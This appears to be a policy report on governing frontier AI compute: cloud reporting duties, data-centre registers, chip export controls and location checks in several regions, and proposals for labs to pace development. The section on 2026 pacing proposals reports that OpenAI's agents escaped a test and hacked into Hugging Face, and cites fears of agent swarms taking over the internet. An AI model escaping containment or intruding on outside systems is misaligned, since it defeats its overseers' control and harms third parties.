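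A competitor such as xAI has the opposite incentive. It might gladly report Anthropic, but also use what it learned about Anthropic's training. Anthropic would then have good reason to keep its most sensitive work on its own chips. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly interested in owning compute, and that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. If these plans succeed, developers and cloud companies will be even less separate.

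A register of large data centres would suit this pattern of ownership better. Utilities know how much power a site uses, and the buildings are visible. Epoch AI used OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 to estimate that its chips were equivalent to 1.7 million H100s. Biden's order required owners to report any cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. That threshold would have missed the 30,000-chip run, so a new register would need a lower one. The register would also show only a site's computing capacity, so inspectors would have to find out how the owner was using it.

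American law reaches most of the important companies, even abroad. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu assess a country's control over AI compute by asking how much of it is on the country's territory, which country's companies own the data centres, and which country's companies supply the chips. If Microsoft owns a data centre in Frankfurt, an American court can use the CLOUD Act, a 2018 statute, to order it to hand over data stored there. Data from Lehdonvirta's Oxford team, published by The New York Times in June 2025, indicated that American and Chinese companies ran more than 90 percent of the data centres that others use for AI. So only Washington and Beijing can count on domestic companies to report on much of the world's AI training.

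### The European Union

American companies dominate the European cloud market. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70 percent of it, and all European providers together about 15 percent. These figures cover every kind of cloud service, but European companies are unlikely to have a larger share of AI computing, which needs the most expensive chips. Mistral, a French AI company, has been building its own data centre near Paris to rely less on other providers.

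Under the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. The cloud company has no such duty. EU legislators could require it to notify the AI Office. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, would be a minor obstacle because it protects people's data and does not cover most information about companies.

The harder case is an American company that trains a model in Iowa and later sells it in Europe. The AI Act covers the model once it reaches the European market, wherever it was trained, but the owner of the Iowa data centre may have no part in the sale. The EU could make reporting a condition of selling cloud services in Europe. Amazon or Microsoft would then have a strong commercial reason to comply, but the American government would probably treat the condition as an attack on American companies. A cloud provider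 under pressure from both sides would tend to report as little as possible.

The EU has more control over public supercomputers. The largest, JUPITER, is at a research centre in Jülich, Germany, and has about 24,000 Nvidia chips comparable to H100s. At 40 percent utilization, a training run using the whole machine would pass the EU's threshold in 12 days and the American threshold in about four months. Researchers and companies have to apply for time on EU supercomputers and describe their projects, so the operators learn about a large run before it starts. The operators don't depend on the customer's money, so they would lose little by telling the AI Office.

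The European Commission also wants to help finance up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips. Even if the chips were only as fast as the H100, one gigafactory could complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. Private investors would own much of each site, so the operators would be under more pressure than JUPITER's to please big customers. But the Commission could write a reporting duty into the funding contracts before construction begins, which would be much quicker than amending the AI Act.

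The owner of a data centre doesn't necessarily control the computing done there. Tran (2026) points out in *Who Can Change Course?* that a model hosted at home may still depend on foreign chips, software and updates, as any model trained on JUPITER would. But for reporting, this dependence matters less than the operator's records, which an EU authority could inspect without asking Nvidia.

### China

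China's AI compute belongs to several kinds of owners. Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and Baidu run large commercial clouds. ByteDance has built a great deal of compute for its own apps and rents some out. The three state-owned national telecom operators (China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom) have become major suppliers and, by their own figures, had roughly an eighth of the national total in mid-2025. Local governments have financed many more data centres, often in poorer western provinces with cheap electricity.

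China's industry ministry put the country's total AI computing capacity in mid-2025 at 788 billion billion operations a second, equivalent to about 800,000 H100s. That is less than half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI alone was using at the end of the year. The comparison is rough because the Chinese figure combines many types of chips. In 2024, TIME reported a similar finding by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, that China had more cloud regions with AI chips than the United States but none that advertised H100s.

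Chinese officials could easily introduce a cloud reporting rule. Cloud companies already verify their customers' identities, and the state appoints the heads of the telecom operators. In 2024 the national committee for cybersecurity standards published a nonbinding framework that recommended registering AI systems above an unspecified level of compute or reasoning ability, so officials there are already familiar with the idea.

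A telecom operator would probably report to the industry ministry, which regulates it, or to the CAC, since its managers' careers depend on obeying. Local governments have weaker reasons to report. According to Chinese press reports in early 2025, up to 80 percent of the computing capacity in some new data centres was idle. An official who had borrowed heavily to build one would be tempted to avoid asking a rare large customer awkward questions. Central authorities have long had trouble getting accurate figures from local officials about debt, pollution and economic growth, and compute figures could be just as unreliable.

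Some developers don't need an outside supplier. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that had bought its own chips, and it trained its V3 model in 2024 on a cluster of 2,048 chips. It reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours. At 35 percent utilization, that is 3.5 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU's threshold. A cloud checkpoint would have missed V3 both because DeepSeek had no outside supplier and because the training run fell below the threshold.

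Other Chinese companies train abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips they couldn't get at home. Local or Singaporean companies often own those data centres, and they have no duty to tell the US or Chinese government how large a training run is. To get that information, each government would have to negotiate with the countries where the data centres are located.

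The more basic difference from the American proposal is that in China the state receiving the report can also own the chips and invest in the developer. Heim and colleagues want a private company to give the government an independent check on developers. The Chinese state would probably learn what it wanted to know, but neither foreign governments nor the Chinese public could confirm the information.

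### India

India already requires the customer checks that the Commerce Department proposed, and goes further by applying them to Indian as well as foreign customers. The same CERT-In directions of 2022 that require companies to report cyber incidents within six hours also require data centres and cloud companies to verify customers' names and contact details, record why each customer wants the service, and keep the information for at least five years after the customer leaves.

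India's directions also showed that the American commenters were right to worry about companies leaving. The directions apply to virtual private networks, which people use to hide their location online, and ExpressVPN, NordVPN and Surfshark removed their servers from India in 2022 rather than collect the required data. An AI developer would find it harder to move thousands of scarce chips, but it could rent chips in another country from the start.

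India's public compute programme offers a better checkpoint. Under the IndiaAI Mission, approved in 2024 with a budget of about $1.25 billion, private companies such as Yotta and E2E Networks own the chips, and the government pays part of the price for approved users. Start-ups can rent a chip for less than a dollar an hour. They have to apply first, so the electronics ministry knows who they are and what they intend to train. The ministry also has a reason to demand accurate usage records, because it is paying part of the bill.

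The American threshold would be far too high for this programme. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received one of the largest awards, 4,096 H100s for six months to build an Indian language model. At 40 percent utilization, it could have performed about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the American threshold. A single developer would need all of the pool's roughly 38,000 chips for about eleven weeks to reach the threshold of 10^26, even if every chip matched an H100, which some do not.

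A chip supplier in the programme would have no reason to hide a large run from the ministry, since the ministry had approved it. But the ministry might not act on a worrying report, because it chose the developers, advertises their models as national achievements and would have to admit that public money had paid for something dangerous. CERT-In would be a slightly more independent recipient, although it belongs to the same ministry.

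Outside the programme, foreign companies are building much larger sites. Google announced in October 2025 that it would spend $15 billion on a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam. An American customer there might train a model above any threshold India adopts. Google would have to answer India's questions about customers, and American authorities could ask for the same records. India could reasonably insist on receiving any report Google sends to Washington about a training run in India.

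### The Gulf

In the UAE and Saudi Arabia, the state or a company close to it often owns the chips, and the largest planned tenants are American. In May 2025, G42 and several American companies announced Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi that G42 would build and OpenAI and Oracle would operate. With chips as efficient as OpenAI's were in 2025, the cluster would have the computing power of about 900,000 H100s, more than China's official total that year. In Saudi Arabia, Humain agreed in November 2025 to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with xAI.

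The owners also have financial ties to their tenants. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and Humain has invested in xAI. If a tenant's training run looked dangerous, stopping it could reduce both the owner's rent and the value of its shares in the tenant.

A report by G42 or Humain to its own government would hardly be a check, because it would go to the officials who chair the companies (the UAE's national security adviser also chairs MGX). The Emirati and Saudi governments could easily find out what was happening in their data centres, but no official outside the ruler's circle would have the authority to question what the companies were doing.

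The American partners are the more useful sources of information on training runs. Under the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, Oracle would have had to report a large training run by a foreign customer in Abu Dhabi, and G42 would have had to identify its own customers if it resold an American company's cloud service. The proposal was never adopted, but American export licences for Gulf data centres can impose similar conditions. G42 and Humain have a strong reason to comply because they need more American chips.

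However, the reports would go to Washington and would mainly concern whether Chinese or other unauthorised customers were using the chips, so a training run by OpenAI in Abu Dhabi would attract little attention even if the model were dangerous. The UAE could also require Oracle to send its reports to a local safety body modelled on the country's nuclear regulator. Oracle needs the government's permission to operate there, so it would probably agree if the body kept the reports confidential. But the UAE would first have to find staff who understood the reports and protect those staff from the data centre's owners.

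## Export controls and location checks on AI chips

The American government can set conditions for a data centre in Abu Dhabi because its export law still applies to chips after they leave the United States. Under a 2018 statute, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulates exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. A dealer in Malaysia who resells an Nvidia server to a company in Shanghai can therefore break American law without dealing with an American.

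### How American law follows a chip

Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on the item, its destination and its user. BIS can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as guards at the data centre, checks on the data centre's customers and regular reports. It also publishes an Entity List of foreign companies that nobody may supply with American goods without a licence. Anyone who deliberately breaks the rules faces up to 20 years in prison. A foreign company may fear being listed even more, because it would lose its American suppliers.

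Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule covers them anyway. It extends American law to goods made abroad with certain American technology, or in a factory that depends on American equipment, if they are going to a destination or buyer that the rule names. Advanced chip factories all use American equipment, so the rule can also cover chips that a foreign company designed. In 2020, the United States tightened the rule against the Chinese company Huawei, then TSMC's second-largest customer, and TSMC stopped supplying it within four months.

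The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extends the controls to how chips in foreign data centres are used. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that it knows will provide a significant amount of compute to a company based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such a customer also needs a licence. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or social media posts.

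Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a "total processing performance" of 12 million. Total processing performance is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes, and summed over all the chips. An H100 scores about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. A customer with that many would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 operations. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 similar chips. A cloud checkpoint would have missed that training run, but this rule would cover it if the chips were in a rented data centre abroad.

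The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is also freer than most American regulators. It can change its rules without prior notice or public comment, according to its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026), and the 2018 statute bars most lawsuits that challenge a rule as arbitrary. Another government could therefore copy this law without having American-style courts, though it would find America's position in the chip market much harder to copy.

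### How to check where a chip is

A licence states where a chip should be, and location verification would test whether it is there. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Since no signal can travel faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be:

Maximum distance = reply time × signal speed ÷ 2

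Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so if a chip licensed for Malaysia responds to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, it is at most 800 kilometres away. Even at the full speed of light, the signal could have travelled only 1,200 kilometres each way. The island of Hainan, in the far south of China, is almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

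A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be congested or the signal may have taken an indirect route, but it gives inspectors a reason to visit. The method also works poorly near a border. Hanoi is about 150 kilometres from China, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip replied within 1.5 milliseconds. The reply also doesn't reveal who is using the chip. A Chinese developer could rent it over the internet while it stayed at its licensed location.

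*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that these timed checks are affordable, though not cheap, and would produce useful leads, but warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings. It recommends combining the checks with physical inspections and letting companies try several methods before BIS chooses one. It also recommends that a single organisation keep track of where each chip belongs, even if the chip changes hands several times, and that a certified third party run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

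The Chip Security Act would require some form of checking. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The department could choose timed checks, on-site audits or another method. Rehman objects that the audits need only be "periodic", so an owner could prepare for them, whereas nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice.

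The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's location-check requirements "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

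The bill is one of three on chips that lawmakers want to include in the annual defence bill. Another, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. It has been in the Senate's version since July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed, Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The measures will probably become law, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but negotiators had not released the final text by 4 December.

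### Whether the American assumptions hold

The controls are based on the assumptions that American companies design the leading AI chips, that allies enforce the same limits, and that host governments accept American conditions. The first assumption is the safest for now, because four American companies, Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD, design most of the world's leading AI chips.

But a company that designs a chip doesn't necessarily know where it ends up. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia sells many chips to server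 makers, whose machines may pass through several dealers before they reach a user.

Huang (2026) told senators in written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that Nvidia had built a tool, Fleet Intelligence, to help detect smuggling, but that no company could stop smuggling alone. He said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it suspected of diverting them. That assurance is narrow, because a seller that asks its customers few questions will rarely suspect them of diversion.

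Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If all of them matched an H100, they would be enough for fifteen clusters of 30,000 chips, each able to complete a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days. In a case announced in December 2025, American prosecutors described how workers had relabelled Nvidia chips with the name of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro. They alleged that the scheme used dummy servers to fool inspectors, but such servers could not have responded to a timed check.

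Friendly governments don't automatically enforce American export controls. In Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), Scott describes reports that Chinese developers use American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Singapore does not generally enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though its fraud law can serve as a substitute when someone has lied. In 2025, when its police investigated servers that may have contained Nvidia chips, prosecutors charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about who would use the servers.

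The United States has turned to pressure. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, except for companies with American headquarters. It also threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls. Threats of this kind work best if governments expect American policy to last, and it has changed often:

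| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | Issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licences worldwide and capped most countries' chip purchases |
| April 2025 | Required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China |
| May 2025 | Announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule |
| July and August 2025 | Allowed H20 sales again, in return for 15 percent of the revenue |
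| September 2025 | Extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed companies (the "affiliates rule") |
| November 2025 | Suspended the affiliates rule for a year |
| December 2025 | Agreed to let China buy the stronger H200, in return for 25 percent of the revenue |
| November 2026 | Suspended the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027, formally repealed the diffusion rule, and restricted remote access |

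The revenue shares are the oddest of these changes, since they let the government profit from sales it had restricted as a danger to national security. Morrison Foerster sees a long-term trend towards stricter controls, despite the reversals. The firm also thinks some of the November rule's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals are open to dispute, so even companies that followed the old guidance may be at risk.

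It is unclear who makes the policy. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although BIS issued it and must enforce it. BIS had only about a dozen export officers abroad in 2025, so it depends heavily on what companies and host governments tell it.

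### Safety or national advantage

Amodei counts chip controls among the measures that safety advocates supported because they kept options open while AI's dangers were still uncertain. A developer can't train a frontier model without enough chips, and fewer frontier developers are easier to regulate. The November rule mentions dangers that also worry safety researchers, including the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. Reliable records of chip locations would also help governments enforce any future limits on training, including limits on American companies.

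The politicians who support the controls mostly talk about winning. Scott told the hearing that there would be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence and that losing was not an option. The November rule would let an American company build a huge data centre in Malaysia without a licence if its supplier filed the required reports. Nobody would have to test the models trained there, although a measure aimed mainly at safety would include some check on them.

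Still, a policy with a nationalist motive can make people safer. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wants both to restrain AI development at home and to keep American chips from China's military. If the controls give American developers a longer lead, the developers could use the extra time to work on safety or to move even faster, and export law doesn't affect that choice. Anthropic disclosed in December that developers now need less compute for a given level of ability, so the lead may also be shorter than one would estimate from the chip figures.

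Huang objects that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. Nvidia would profit from that, but the argument also applies to safety. A customer who switches to Huawei's chips no longer has to accept location checks or any other American condition. Stricter conditions make switching more attractive, at least once Huawei can make enough chips.

### The European Union

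The AI diffusion rule would have let ten EU member states, including France, Germany and the Netherlands, buy unlimited chips, while capping purchases by the other seventeen, including Poland. The European Commission objected that the EU was a single market, and the rule's repeal removed the problem. None of the November rule's five new destinations is in the EU. But a European cloud company would now need an American licence to rent a thousand H100s to Alibaba, regardless of European law. The EU's "blocking statute" forbids companies from obeying certain American sanctions on Cuba and Iran, but the EU has not extended it to chips.

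The EU has its own export control law but no common licensing office. A 2021 regulation lists the "dual-use" goods, those with both civilian and military uses, that need a licence to leave the EU. National authorities decide on applications, and a member state can add goods to the list it enforces for reasons of public security, so an exporter may get a different answer in Budapest than in Berlin. For many years the EU list mainly followed international agreements that require unanimity, and Russia belongs to the most important one. In 2025 the EU added several technologies, including some advanced computing chips, that Russia's opposition had kept off the international list.

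Europe's main power over AI chips lies with one Dutch company, ASML, the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips. After American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld permission to sell these machines to China since 2019. In 2023 it also required licences for some of ASML's older machines, and it has tightened the rules since. The controls cost ASML business in a country that accounted for more than a third of its sales in 2024. When the United States extended its foreign direct product rule to more chipmaking equipment in December 2024, it exempted the Netherlands and Japan in return for their own controls.

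An ally can replace an American rule with its own and keep the incentive, but here that ally is the Netherlands, not the EU. If the Commission wanted to make safety a condition of selling ASML's machines, it would have to persuade the Dutch government, which weighs the interests of the country's largest company and its relations with Washington.

Such a position caused trouble for the Netherlands in 2025. On 30 September, as the American affiliates rule appeared, the Dutch government issued an order allowing it to block major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner. It said it feared the company would move its technology out of Europe. China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, which finished most of the company's chips, and European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Nexperia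 makes simple, cheap chips, but a dispute over AI chips could escalate in the same way.

### China

China is the main target of the controls, and its officials treat American tracking proposals as a threat. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chip to China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The CAC cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia answered that its chips had no backdoors or remote off switches, and the CAC published no evidence of any.

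Chinese security officials could be suspicious of location checks even without such evidence. The Chip Security Act covers chips exported to any foreign country, so it would apply to an H200 that Nvidia sold to China legally. The chip might then have to respond to a server run by an organisation that the American government had approved. BIS has a similar problem with physical inspections, because its officers can visit a Chinese company only with the Chinese commerce ministry's cooperation. In 2022 BIS began to restrict companies whose government had blocked or delayed a visit. The ministry then allowed many overdue visits, but the threat of restrictions works only on companies that still want American goods.

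The Chinese government has been trying to reduce the number of American AI chips in China. In September 2025, according to the Financial Times, the Cyberspace Administration of China told the largest technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Reuters reported two months later that the government had ordered state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C combines two processors to reach about 80 percent of an H100's speed on paper, but China struggles to make enough advanced chips without ASML's best chipmaking machines. The smuggling suggests that Chinese developers would still rather use Nvidia's. In late 2025, Chinese customs officers began searching ports for Nvidia chips to protect the domestic industry, and they may have stopped some of the shipments that American officials were also looking for.

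China has also copied the American rules, and much more successfully than Kahn-Freund's views on legal borrowing would suggest. It refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and chipmaking equipment. On 9 October 2025, its commerce ministry announced a Chinese version of the foreign direct product rule. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The ministry would decide case by case whether to license rare earths for making advanced chips or for AI research with potential military uses. American law usually ignores controlled American parts worth up to 25 percent of a foreign product's value, although the November 2026 rule has no such exemption.

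The announcement changed American policy within weeks. After Presidents Trump and Xi met on 30 October, China suspended the new rule for a year and the United States suspended its affiliates rule. The one thing the American method depends on is a supply that others can't easily replace. China had such a supply and didn't need independent courts or a free press to use it. A Chinese licence could in principle require foreign chipmakers to sell only to AI developers that pass safety tests. So far China has used its controls as a bargaining tool, much as the United States has.

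### India

India was subject to American export controls for decades. In the 1980s it asked to buy a powerful Cray supercomputer. The US government feared that India would use it to design nuclear weapons, so it offered a weaker model for weather forecasting, with limits on its use. India bought that model but also founded a national computing centre in 1988, which completed an Indian supercomputer three years later. The United States made its restrictions much tighter after India's nuclear tests in 1998.

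The United States then changed its policy toward India, largely because of China. It agreed to cooperate on civilian nuclear power in 2008, took India's space and defence research agencies off the Entity List in 2011, and in 2018 gave India the easier access to sensitive technology that it gives close allies. Yet the diffusion rule of January 2025 put India among the countries whose chip purchases it capped. The repeal lifted that threat, and in February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI. The November rule does not add India to its list of risky destinations.

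India's 2009 agreement with the United States on weapons shows how it might handle location checks. India accepted that American officials could verify how it used American arms, but only at a time and place it agreed to. Opposition politicians still called this a loss of sovereignty. A timed check from a foreign server would be harder to schedule, and the government would probably want an Indian organisation to run the landmark servers. CSET's proposal for a certified third party would allow this, provided that BIS trusts the Indian organisation's reports.

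India has its own list of controlled goods and joined three of the four main international export-control groups between 2016 and 2018. China has opposed its entry to the fourth, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India enforces United Nations sanctions but not those of individual countries. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that an Indian drug company had shipped more than 1,000 servers with advanced AI chips, worth about $300 million, to Russia. The United States restricts such sales, but the company had apparently broken no Indian law. India could close this gap by adding AI chips to its list, but it would lose some trade with Russia, an old partner, and gain mainly American goodwill. India has no equivalent of ASML's chipmaking machines or China's rare earths, so export controls it designed itself would have little effect on AI developers elsewhere.

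### The Gulf

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have needed American licences for the best AI chips since 2023, because the US government feared that Chinese companies would get access to them. The Emirati company G42 had close ties to Huawei at the time. It agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under a security agreement that the American and Emirati governments supported. G42 cut its Chinese ties because it wanted American chips more than Chinese ones, not because any Emirati law required it to.

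In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, provided they meet strict security and reporting requirements. The department did not publish the detailed terms. To meet the requirements, a data centre would need to control who enters the building, check its customers and account for its chips.

A contract like this may bind a Gulf government where a general rule would not. The ruler of Abu Dhabi could exempt G42 from a local law on AI safety, but he can't change an American licence. Each licence also covers only a small part of the chips the Gulf states want (the planned Stargate UAE cluster alone would need several hundred thousand), so BIS could refuse the next shipment if G42 broke its promises. Chips also age quickly, so a buyer that lost its supplier would fall behind within a few years even if it kept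 its existing chips.

The UAE has accepted stricter terms before and has kept to them. In its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, it gave up the right to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory in return for being able to buy American nuclear technology. Saudi Arabia resisted the same terms for more than a decade, which suggests that whether this method works depends on how badly a buyer wants the goods and what else it can get.

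Enforcement of the licences also depends on American politics. The UAE has promised huge investments in the United States, and an administration that wants them may overlook a breach. In 2025 the Emirati investment company MGX paid for a $2 billion stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital dollar issued by the Trump family's company. The White House denied that this was connected with the chip agreements. Congress and the American press can at least ask about such deals, but nobody in Abu Dhabi has a comparable role.

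The published aims of the licences concern China, and they include no test for dangerous models. BIS could add one, for example by requiring G42 to let outside experts evaluate any frontier model trained on the licensed chips and to send the results to both governments. The UAE could also use its 2021 law on sensitive exports to set conditions for chips leaving its ports, which would matter because Dubai is one of the world's busiest re-export hubs. But Emirati officials have more reason to satisfy the supplier of their future chips than to police re-exports on their own.

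## Agreements among rival developers to slow down

Courts, verifiers, regulators and chip suppliers restrain a developer from outside. In 2026, people who run or work for the leading laboratories began asking for a way for the laboratories to restrain themselves, provided their rivals did the same. A laboratory that slows down alone may be overtaken by a less careful one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each act in their own interest and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

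### The proposals of 2026

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the accident had forced the company to pause training, and later that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios. A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The blogger thezvi stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that they wanted to be able to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now.

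On 4 September, in a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the laboratories to agree on a pacing framework immediately.

Anthropic's chief executive published his own plan eight days later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI research, and he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents like OpenAI's could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

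- Each developer gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, as some banks do for their supervisors.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Dario Amodei the same day. The newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026) also lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella as a supporter and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as a dissenter. Support was firmest for the first step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman promised to admit evaluators too, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Neither reply set a limit on any developer's progress.

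In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turned the plan into an outline for a federal law, though he still opposed a general pause. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally, let the government or licensed testers block it, and admit embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. This wait would be automatic, unlike an emergency stop order, which requires an official to find a danger first. Companies also could not pass certain capability levels without matching progress in safety.

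David Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Karpf had made a related objection from a very different political position in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. A company in the lead gains the most if everyone keeps their place. Amodei's rules would bind Anthropic and exempt small start-ups, which weakens the charge, but they could still make it harder for a rival to catch up.

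### How much time a wait buys

Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though its safety and security staff can use it. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors.

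A simple calculation supports the longer wait. If a developer needs 120 days to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it, six generations would take 236 days, with the last taking less than four. A 14-day wait before each generation would raise the total to 320 days, and a 75-day wait would raise it to 686. Either wait would achieve Amodei's main purpose, which is to stop the cycle from shrinking to almost nothing. But only the longer one comes near the "extra year or two" that he thinks safety researchers could use well.

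In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He supposes that six more generations might be enough to reach a critical level, in which case a 14-day wait per generation would add twelve weeks. The actual delay may be shorter, because researchers could spend each wait preparing experiments with the previous model and run them as soon as it ended.

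A legally required wait would also need a definition of a "significantly more capable" model and a way to tell safety research from capability research. A model that fixes a bug in the software used to train other models may be doing both. Embedded evaluators could examine such cases, but a cloud company that only measures compute could not.

### Acting alone, by agreement or by law

The plan assumes that a few private rivals lead the field, that their boards are free to give up profit, and that competition law is the main obstacle to an agreement. How much each assumption matters depends on how the developers slow down.

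A developer can slow down on its own immediately and without legal risk. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and says it will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. But it calls its voluntary steps experiments and can end them at any time. Parekh reports that, according to Amodei, the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is therefore a real sacrifice, and a long series of such delays would put Anthropic behind its rivals.

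An agreement would deal with that problem, since each company would wait only if the others did. It would also create the legal one.

A law would bind every developer, including those that never wanted to wait, and obeying it wouldn't be collusion. The companies can lobby for one together because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust suits since 1961. Such a law would need a majority in Congress and a president willing to sign it. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, though Amodei reports that a White House accord has since recommended steps similar to embedded evaluators.

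### Why a joint delay could break American law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement outright, or "per se", without considering the companies' reasons, and these normally include agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause looks very much like an agreement to limit output, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

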